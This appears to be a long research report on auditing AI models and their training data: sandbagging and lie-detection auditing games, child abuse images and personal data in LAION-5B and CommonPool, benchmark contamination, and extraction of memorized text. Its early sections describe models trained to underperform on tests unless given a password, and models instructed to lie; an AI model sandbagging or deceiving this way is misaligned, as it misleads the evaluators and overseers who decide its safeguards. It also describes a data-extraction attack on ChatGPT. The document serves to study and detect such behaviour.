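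The human auditor had an easier task than many auditors would, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. The auditor also worked at Anthropic and had done this kind of work before. Still, the test was unusually clean, because the summary and the transcripts covered the same models.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a model sandbagged on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which auditors had to identify sandbagging models. Unlike the auditors in Anthropic's hidden-objective game, they also had to clear models that were not sandbagging.

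The red team prepared two sandbaggers, code-named Cedar and Oak, which it trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three benign models, Baobab, Maple and Yew. To mislead the auditors, it gave some of the models harmless but odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

In the first phase, a team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly and were more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, write in a commentary that the auditors thought there was a 25% chance that one of the actual sandbaggers was sandbagging, and called it "the only model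 that should be deployed."

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. They correctly classified two of the five models, Cedar and Maple, both of which they had got wrong in the first phase. They again wrongly accused Baobab and Yew of sandbagging, and they failed to identify Oak as a sandbagger. Cedar was the only sandbagger they had missed in the first phase, so they must have been right about Oak then. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct classifications on average.

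Each method failed for a different reason. The transcripts were misleading because the red team had trained a sandbagger to match a weaker model's next-token probabilities, so its deliberate errors looked like a weaker model's genuine errors. The probes detected deception in Cedar on several tests, so the auditors had good evidence against it from the start. But the double negatives also set off the probes on Baobab, and the auditors could not tell which detections to trust.

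Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Training on a single correct example restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors missed Oak partly because they ran out of time before setting up training for every test. Later analysis showed that Oak would have improved greatly on a hacking test they had skipped.

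Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for judging whether it was holding back. For evaluators who only need to measure abilities, Taylor and colleagues recommend, in the short term, training every model on a few correct answers before testing it. They caution that this may work less well on models that sandbag strategically than on password-locked models.

### Trading access for data and computing power

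All of these games had few auditors or few models, and most changed several kinds of access at once. Goyal and colleagues instead used small neural networks as auditors, which they could train tens of thousands of times with different resources. They varied three resources together:

- Access began with the model's outputs and then added its raw scores or log-probabilities. After that came its hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal computation, one at a time from the output back toward the input.
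- Data was the number of queries or transcripts available.
- Compute was the size of the auditing network.

The researchers measured how well the network did its job with each combination of access and data, then drew contour lines through the combinations that gave equally good results. If a line connects a point with high access and little data to a point with low access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute data for access.

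**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the auditing network 4 to 100 queries and responses from each. Extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, and a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

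More access mattered little because the gap between the two groups is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor already has. The main difficulty is noise from a small sample. If an auditor sends *n* queries, half for each group, and compares the averages of the yes-or-no answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. The auditor can learn something from hidden layers about how the model would treat other people, but extra queries reduce the noise directly.

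**Falsified answers.** The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. To make the cheating hard to spot, they chose a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, detection stayed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. A "yes" is a plausible answer from a model the auditor has never seen. The auditor would have to know how that model treats that input to tell that the answer was false.

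On average across the amounts of data and compute, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers discard. These details can reveal that the response belongs to another input. This assumes that the developer hands over the real activations for the substituted input. A developer who also fabricated the activations would be harder to catch, though faking several consistent layers is more difficult than flipping an answer.

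The third task tested lie detection on transcripts from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model has hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. In one, Llama replies that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine rather than a city. The auditing network received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The table gives the largest auditing network's average AUROC across the four models.

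| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, an auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (0.92) did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90), but the difference varied a great deal between models. The auditor with the hidden layer did much better on Qwen (0.98 to 0.88) and modestly better on Llama. The two were practically equal on Gemma, and the one with more transcripts did better on Mistral (0.88 to 0.85). A rule about how much access auditors need could therefore suit one model and not another.

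The hidden layer is probably so useful because the model processed the instruction to deceive before it replied, which left a trace in its activations. One layer gives most of the benefit, presumably because later layers retain much of what earlier ones computed.

The text-only results understate what black-box auditors can do, because the auditing network received only a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order, and had no general knowledge. Almost anyone with an encyclopedia could see that the statement about Bishkek is false. Access to hidden layers would be more valuable for lies that an auditor can't check, such as a model's claim that it doesn't know something.

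Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on lies of that sort. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on three new kinds. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, it deliberately chose the wrong answer to such a question, and here the detectors were close to chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). In the third, it made false claims about its own character.

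The detectors had probably learned to recognize traces of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. On Llama, they lost the least accuracy on lies about character, where the hidden instructions could also tell the model to lie. Overfitting would also explain why extra resources sometimes made the detectors worse. With all layers available, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average AUROC on new kinds of lie from 0.70 to 0.67. For the deliberately wrong answers, log-probabilities worked better than hidden layers, perhaps because they contain less information specific to one kind of lie.

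### The problem with planted flaws

In all of these experiments, researchers created the flaw or told the model how to misbehave, because they needed to know the right answer to score the auditors. The results may therefore not hold for flaws that arise by accident.

Some planted flaws are probably too easy to find. *AuditBench* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a flaw that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Anthropic's Haiku model was trained on documents that spelled out its flaw. It revealed information about reward-model mistakes in 2.4% of the texts it generated from an empty prompt, which one of the researchers attributes to this training. The documents also gave the three winning teams evidence to find. A company's real training data may contain no passage that explains what is wrong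 with the model.

Other planted flaws may be too hard to find. The red team in the sandbagging game set out to fool the auditors and trained the underperformance directly into the models. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal that it was doing so in its chain of thought.

The experiments also overlap, which makes their results less independent. The replication, the main results of AuditBench and both sandbaggers all relied on Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the four models in the lie-detection study. Most of the games tested only whether auditors could find a flaw, not whether they would wrongly accuse a sound model. The sandbagging game tested both, and most of the errors were false accusations.

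These weaknesses affect the exact figures more than the basic pattern. Auditors could not recover information their materials did not contain, as with falsified yes-or-no answers, and they often overlooked evidence they did have. Training data was the most valuable material in the one game that offered it, but the researchers had put the explanation in that data themselves.

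## What did searches of training data find that developers had not reported?

In the auditing games, researchers knew what to look for in the training data because they had planted it. Outsiders have also searched real datasets, most of which developers had collected from the web. They found child abuse images, passports, and the questions and answers from widely used tests. Developers had often acknowledged that such material might be present but rarely knew how much there was. Almost all of these searches used public datasets, because the leading AI companies don't release theirs. Outsiders have had to rely on indirect signs to study those companies' models.

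### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION drew the links and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Users of the list download the images themselves. Developers trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of LAION-5B.

LAION documented its dataset more fully than most developers do. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) reported that an automatic classifier had flagged 3% of the images as not safe for work. They kept these images so that researchers could study them, and published the classifier's score for each one. They gave illegal content one sentence, saying they had filtered it out with the help of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They warned that automated filters are "far from perfect"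 but did not report how much this filter had removed or had probably missed.

The appendix to *LAION-5B* includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents and uses. In it, LAION disclosed that the data included sexually explicit, racist and abusive material. LAION strongly advised against using the dataset unmodified for any product, saying this would be "neither safe nor responsible."

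LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that their software might collect child abuse images, according to public chats described in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began a systematic search that September. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the captions and tipped him off.

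Thiel's team compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, with child protection organizations' lists of known abuse images, without viewing the images. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or slightly altered ones. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined both kinds with classifiers and a search for similar images, which turned up new candidates for outside organizations to verify. LAION's published safety scores made this practical by letting Thiel narrow the search to about 32 million entries (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

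The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The researchers thought even this was probably "a significant undercount." They had examined less than 1% of the entries, and a list of known images can't identify a new one. The confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million entries, so someone who checked a million entries at random would most likely have found none.

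LAION (2023) withdrew the dataset on December 19, the day before Stanford published the report, but maintained that it had applied "rigorous filters" before release. It later complained that it had only a day to act because it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist and not from Stanford.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION had compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. The matches it lists for each source add up to more than that, 2,861, presumably because some images were on more than one list.

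LAION considers 2,236 an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But the limit applies only to images that the organizations had catalogued by July 2024. LAION implicitly allowed for others by also removing about 65 million entries that combined a high safety score with suspicious keywords. Removing so many entries also prevents anyone from finding the illegal links simply by comparing the old list with the new one.

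The search showed much more about the dataset than about the models trained on it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that models such as Stable Diffusion had trained directly on child abuse images. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, replied that it had used a filtered part of the dataset, but did not say whether that part contained any of the images. The Stanford report itself argued only that the images probably had some influence, and that a model could also produce such material by combining what it had learned separately about children and about sex.

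Stanford recommended that developers withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. By September 2024 the startup Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

### Passports, résumés and faces in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, from 2023, is a larger list of the same kind, with 12.8 billion images and captions. Its developers wrote in the datasheet for *DataComp* (2023) that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They provided software that blurs faces as users download the images, and warned that it could fail. In their tests, the face detector caught about 91% of faces.

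The warnings were accurate, but they didn't specify what kinds of documents were in the data or how many people were affected. To investigate this, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The researchers extracted the text from the remaining images and ran a program that searches for personal information. The program often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers, so the researchers counted only documents they had checked by eye.

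The researchers found credit cards with security codes, driver's licenses, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, including documents that belonged to children. A keyword search for résumés turned up 3,634 images that they could download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these to a real person, usually through LinkedIn, and counted a match only if at least three details, such as job title or graduation year, were the same. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, they estimated that the whole contained between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a background check result, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

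To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it found a face where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers looked at all of these:

- 854 showed human faces
- 357 showed drawings or cartoons
- 234 showed no face at all

If 854 images in every 100,000 contain a missed face, the full dataset has about 109 million such images. The researchers give a range of 100 to 119 million. The privacy risk is somewhat smaller than this figure suggests, because most of the missed faces are smaller than 20 by 20 pixels and would be hard to recognize. But the figure is also a minimum, since both detectors will have missed some faces.

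The download software also saves the hidden data that cameras attach to photographs. Of the images with location tags, about 29% had precise coordinates, and roughly 6% of those also included someone's full name.

CommonPool's developers intended it for academic research, but its license permits commercial use. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit. Nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models were trained on CommonPool.

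A small random sample was enough here because résumés and faces are common. It would have worked badly for LAION-5B, where a 0.1% sample would have contained one of the 1,008 confirmed images on average and had about a 37% chance of containing none.

### What a filter removed from C4

Google's researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from web pages archived in April 2019, and trained a language model called T5 on it. They described their filters and published code for recreating the corpus, but running the code cost thousands of dollars, and they provided little information about the resulting text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated the corpus, made it available for download and published some of the first documentation of its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

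Google's patent search contributed more text to the corpus than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many were probably machine translations. Some were also scans that software had converted to text, misreading some words. The corpus therefore contained a good deal of text that no person had written in English, even though its creators had filtered it to keep natural English.

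The most important finding was about text that a filter had removed. The filter deleted any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, and Google's researchers had described it as a way to remove offensive language. Dodge and colleagues recreated the corpus without the filter and found that it had removed 30 million pages and about a fifth of the text. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

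The filter also affected dialects unequally. It removed 42% of the pages that a program classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The exact percentages are uncertain because the program was trained to recognize dialects from tweets, and very few web pages received either of the first two labels.

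Nobody could have discovered this from the finished corpus, because the deleted pages were no longer in it. The word list was public, but a reader could only guess at its effects. To measure them, researchers needed the data from before and after filtering.

### Searching a corpus for test questions

Researchers have used the same public datasets to look for data contamination. The most direct method is to search the training text for each test question. Dodge and colleagues looked for exact matches in C4, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For tests that require a model to write text, such as a summary, they found between 2% and 25% of the correct answers in the corpus.

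An exact match isn't always a problem. In one test, a model has to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. A model that has read a sentence still has to work out whether that sentence answers a new question.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched four public corpora for 82 test sets. They used a stricter rule, counting a question only if all of its parts appeared in the same document. Most of the test sets were clean, but for 15 of them, at least 5% of the questions appeared in one of the corpora. Every question in COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, was in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model.

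The researchers also counted duplicates and personal data in ten corpora. About half of RedPajama's documents were copies of others. Raw counts of personal data can be very misleading. When the researchers checked 100 matches for each corpus by hand, all of the supposed email addresses in RedPajama were real, but only 7% of the supposed phone numbers in the captions of LAION's English subset were.

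Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched 46 terabytes of text for 24 tests. They compressed the text into an index less than half its original size, which can count the occurrences of a phrase in seconds. They then divided each question into overlapping passages of 50 characters, starting a new passage at every word, and calculated:

share found = passages that appear in the corpus / all passages in the question

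They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80%. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in DCLM-baseline, a filtered public corpus with text up to 2022, and in the Common Crawl archive from January 2025.

| Test | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 archive |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 27.7% | 13.5% |
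| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0% | 0% |

The older tests are more contaminated in DCLM-baseline, probably because it is larger and its developers selected high-quality pages from many years. The newer math tests had begun to appear by January 2025, although the 10% figure for AIME 2024 represents only three questions.

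Xu and colleagues had a language model read the matching documents. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test, and 11% appeared without the answer. Another 1% were false alarms, short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which occurred in an unrelated dialogue. In the January 2025 archive, 58% appeared with the answer in the same form, 30% appeared without it, and 3% were false alarms.

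This method is more likely to miss contamination than to report it falsely, because a paraphrase, a translation or even a change in capitalization prevents a match. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched by meaning instead. In the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it found equivalent versions of 78% of the problems in a test based on the programming site Codeforces. It also found that training a model on such versions raised the model's score. Developers who remove only exact matches can therefore leave a lot of contamination in their data.

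With OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in April 2025, a user can select a response from one of the institute's own models and see within seconds which passages appear word for word in the trillions of tokens the model trained on. This helps users check whether the model copied a calculation or a surprising fact. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from the matching document, and a common phrase may have thousands of sources.

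### How much contamination matters

Contamination doesn't always inflate a test score. If 27.7% of MMLU had leaked and the leak raised a model's accuracy on those questions by 10 percentage points, its overall score would be about 2.8 points too high.

The advantage from leaked questions varies between tests. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' accuracy on contaminated and clean questions. Models were generally significantly more accurate on the contaminated questions in ARC and in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but accuracy differed little on MMLU. Leaked questions might be easier or harder than the rest, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the leak.

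These researchers didn't have the models' training data, so they looked for each question with a search engine and checked whether Common Crawl had archived the page. They estimated that between 1% and 47% of the questions had leaked, depending on which of the six tests they checked. Anyone can use this method, which cost them about $900 in search fees. But it shows what a developer could have collected, not what it used, and it can't detect leaks through private or purchased data. The results also depend on the matching rule. These researchers found enough leaked HellaSwag questions to measure an effect, while Xu and colleagues classified none as dirty in any of the four corpora for which they report results.

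### Testing the weights

A researcher who has a model's weights but not its training data can test whether the model remembers the questions. Mingqi Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) to try to explain other researchers' strange finding that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models improved greatly at mathematics after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random. Other models, such as Llama, did not.

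Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and asked it to continue. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions, many of which lacked the information needed to solve them. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the questions and correctly answered 2.4%.

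Llama's low score is some evidence that the endings of the math problems are hard to guess, but Qwen might be better at guessing. The researchers therefore repeated the test with problems published after Qwen2.5's release, and Qwen completed none of them. They also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. On these, Qwen improved reliably only when the rewards were correct. The random rewards had probably helped it recall answers it already knew.

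This is strong evidence that Qwen saw many of the questions in training, but it doesn't show where they came from. Xu and colleagues found at most 7.8% of MATH-500 in any of their corpora. Alibaba may have used other sources, or an exact search may have missed formulas that looked different on web pages.

### Testing log-probabilities

Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test that needs only log-probabilities and relies on the order of the questions. Most test sets are published in an arbitrary order, so a model that was not trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. If the model has memorized part of the file, it may assign the published order a higher probability.

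The auditor adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the whole test in its original order, then does the same for many random orders. If the model has not seen the file, the original is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. This gives a standard measure of chance:

*p* = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the original) / (1 + number of random orders)

With 99 random orders, the original would come first by luck only once in 100 tries. The auditor can so choose the rate of false alarms in advance, which is rare among methods for detecting contamination. An auditor who accepts a 5% rate and runs 40 tests should still expect about two false alarms. The guarantee fails if the original order isn't arbitrary, for example if the questions are sorted by topic.

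To measure how much their method misses, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included several test sets. In the main experiment, the method detected every set that appeared ten or more times but none that appeared only once. It also can't detect questions scattered across the web or shuffled before training. When the researchers applied it to five public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination. These limits mean the result doesn't rule out the more ordinary contamination that Xu and colleagues found.

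### Writing new questions

Researchers who have only chat access can write a new test that resembles the old one. If a model does much worse on the new questions, it may have learned the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, tried this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The problems were similar to those in GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of answers.

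Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. But the relationship was moderate, so other kinds of overfitting probably contributed, such as choosing training data that resembles the test.

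Small drops are hard to interpret. For a model that gets about 80% of both tests right, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about three points either way, so a drop of 2 points could be chance, but a drop of 8 points is clearly too large. A new test may also be slightly harder than the old one by accident. This is less likely for GSM1k, because some models scored equally well on both tests.

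Later researchers have relied on new questions. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on math contests as soon as the problems came out, and found strong signs that AIME 2024 had leaked into training data. For *First Proof* (2026), a group of mathematicians took ten questions from their own unpublished research and at first released the answers only in encrypted form. This method prevents contamination but doesn't measure it, because there is no older version for comparison. New questions also can't protect a test if an agent can look up the answers while taking it.

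Chat access has sometimes exposed contamination more directly. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems. It had used one model to question others about the test, and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem description for some of the tasks. This proves that those tasks had leaked, but it doesn't show how many others had, since a model may have seen a problem without being able to reproduce it.

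### Guessing whether one text was in the training data

The methods above look for a whole test or a long quotation. It is much harder to determine whether a model trained on one particular document, a task researchers call membership inference. Researchers usually look for unusually high log-probabilities, assuming that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. But a text may also get high log-probabilities because it is simple or resembles thousands of others.

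In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tested several of these methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. In most settings the methods barely did better than chance. The models had seen most documents only about once among hundreds of billions of tokens, which leaves little trace. Many documents outside the training data also shared long phrases with documents in it, which made the two groups hard to tell apart.

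Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but their comparisons were flawed. They often took the training documents from before a certain date and the non-training documents from after it, so a method could succeed by recognizing newer topics. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr (2024) found in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that, on eight published datasets, simple classifiers that did not use a model outperformed the best methods that did.

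Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) later tried an attack that needed far more compute because it involved training many comparison models, some with the document and some without it. It worked better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Almost no outsider could afford to run this attack on a large commercial model.

Even a fairly good detector would produce mostly false positives if few of the suspected documents were in the training data. Suppose it flags 20% of the documents that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not. If 100 of 10,000 suspected documents were in the training data, it would correctly flag 20 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

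Oren's method avoids some of these problems because it combines weak evidence from a whole test set and makes a fair comparison between the original order and shuffled versions of the same text. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, as some models do with books, that is also much better evidence that it was trained on the passage than a high probability is. To find out whether a model was trained on an ordinary document that it can't recite, outsiders usually need the training data itself.

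### What developers report about contamination

Some developers have searched their own training data and published the results. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, a bug in its filter left some test questions in the training data. Dodge and colleagues recount that OpenAI disclosed this and, because retraining would have cost too much, estimated the effect on the scores. For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character passages from each test question, then compared the scores with and without the questions that matched. It also disclosed that part of a test called BIG-bench had entered the training data by mistake, and left that test out of its results.

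Outsiders would probably never have learned about the bug or the mistake without these disclosures. But they can't repeat the searches, try another matching rule or see which questions matched, and the choice of rule can change the result completely. Alibaba had described a filter for Qwen2.5-Math that removed training examples if they shared a sequence of 13 tokens with a test question and were similar enough overall. Qwen could still complete more than half of the questions in MATH-500. The filter may have missed reworded copies, or Alibaba may have applied it to only some of the data, but only someone with the data could find out which.

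A developer's score can also mislead if it comes from a different model than the one released to the public. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta said in the announcement's small print that it had tested an "experimental chat version." Users who downloaded the released weights soon noticed that the version on LMArena gave longer answers and used many more emojis than the released one.

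LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers behind the votes, and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions. Meta could improve its rank without any contamination by submitting a model with a more popular style.

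Meta also had many chances to choose a favorable version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The public ranking omitted the variants that Meta decided not to publish. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

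## How much memorized text did outsiders find with data, weights or chat access?

Outside researchers with only chat access have proved that commercial models stored long passages and, in a few cases, nearly whole books. Those with the weights could measure how much of a particular book a model had stored, including passages it would almost never produce in conversation. Those who also had the training data could study why a model memorized some text and not the rest.

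### Confirming what GPT-2 had memorized

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, suspected that GPT-2 had memorized some of the 40 gigabytes of web pages OpenAI trained it on. Many people at the time assumed that large language models memorized very little, and GPT-2 predicted new text almost as well as its training text on average. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as text that GPT-2 predicted easily but an ordinary file-compression program compressed poorly.

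The researchers picked 1,800 candidates and searched for each one on Google. A match proved only that the text was on the web, and OpenAI had not released the training data, so they sent all 1,800 to OpenAI, which searched the data. In total, they identified 604 memorized passages. Most were news, error logs, licenses and similar text, but 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. Some passages appeared in only one document.

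Because a person had to check every candidate, the confirmed text was bound to be a small fraction of what GPT-2 had memorized. Later papers estimated that it made up 0.00000015% or 0.00001% of the training data, depending on the calculation, and described this as a loose lower bound.

### What public training data added

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues studied the GPT-Neo models. Because the models' training data, the Pile, is public, they could prompt a model with text from it and check whether the continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, GPT-J, had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

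They also drew a second sample of about 500,000 sequences, which deliberately included a lot of repeated text, to find out what makes memorization more likely:

- **Model size:** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of sequences that a model could complete by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition:** Models rarely completed sequences that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but often completed those that occurred hundreds of times.
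- **Prompt length:** GPT-J completed 33% of the sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

These percentages describe the second sample and would be much lower for the Pile as a whole. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

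Nobody could have measured the effect of repetition without the data, because the weights don't record how often a passage occurred. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) used an even fuller release, from the developers of the Pythia models, who published the training data and copies of each model saved at many points during training. These copies showed that a lot of memorization happens early. But the release did not include the optimizer states, the running averages that help determine each update to the weights, so the researchers had to omit one term from their calculation and estimate another.

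### A substitute for ChatGPT's training data

There were two possible reasons researchers had found so much more memorized text with the Pile than in GPT-2. Prompts taken from the training data might draw out far more text than an outsider's prompts, or outsiders might already have been drawing out plenty of training text without being able to recognize it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine models with public training data in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They used the outsider's method from the GPT-2 study to generate a billion tokens from each model, then searched the training data by computer for matches of at least 50 tokens. They found about 365,000 to 2.9 million different memorized sequences per model. The earlier shortfall therefore came mostly from the difficulty of checking whether text was memorized.

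The researchers then tested ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so they combined several public web datasets into a nine-terabyte substitute. ChatGPT seemed to reproduce almost no training text in normal use, but they found a type of prompt that made it stop responding in its usual chat style and produce memorized text 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. For $200 in query fees, they recovered more than 10,000 passages that matched the substitute. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

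Other people had noticed ChatGPT's strange output that summer and posted about it, but they did not realize that it contained training data, and neither did Nasr and colleagues at first. Anyone with chat access could see the text, but identifying it as training data required a large corpus to compare it with.

If ChatGPT reproduced a document that was missing from the nine-terabyte substitute corpus, the researchers would not have counted it. False matches were much less likely. When the researchers compared recent news articles with older web data, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to set their 50-token rule.

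### Why log-probabilities matter

A researcher with chat access has to wait for a model to produce a passage. Someone with the weights can calculate how likely it is to do so. They run the model once over the known text, read off the probability it assigns to each actual next token, and multiply:

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

In practice, the computer adds the log-probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives the same result without rounding tiny numbers to zero. If a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each of 50 tokens, the probability of the whole passage is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. At 0.90 per token, it falls to about 0.005, and at 0.87 to about 0.001.

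The chance that a passage appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the passage, a researcher needs seven attempts if P is 0.36 and about 3,000 if P is 0.001. A researcher with the weights can calculate P in a single pass in either case.

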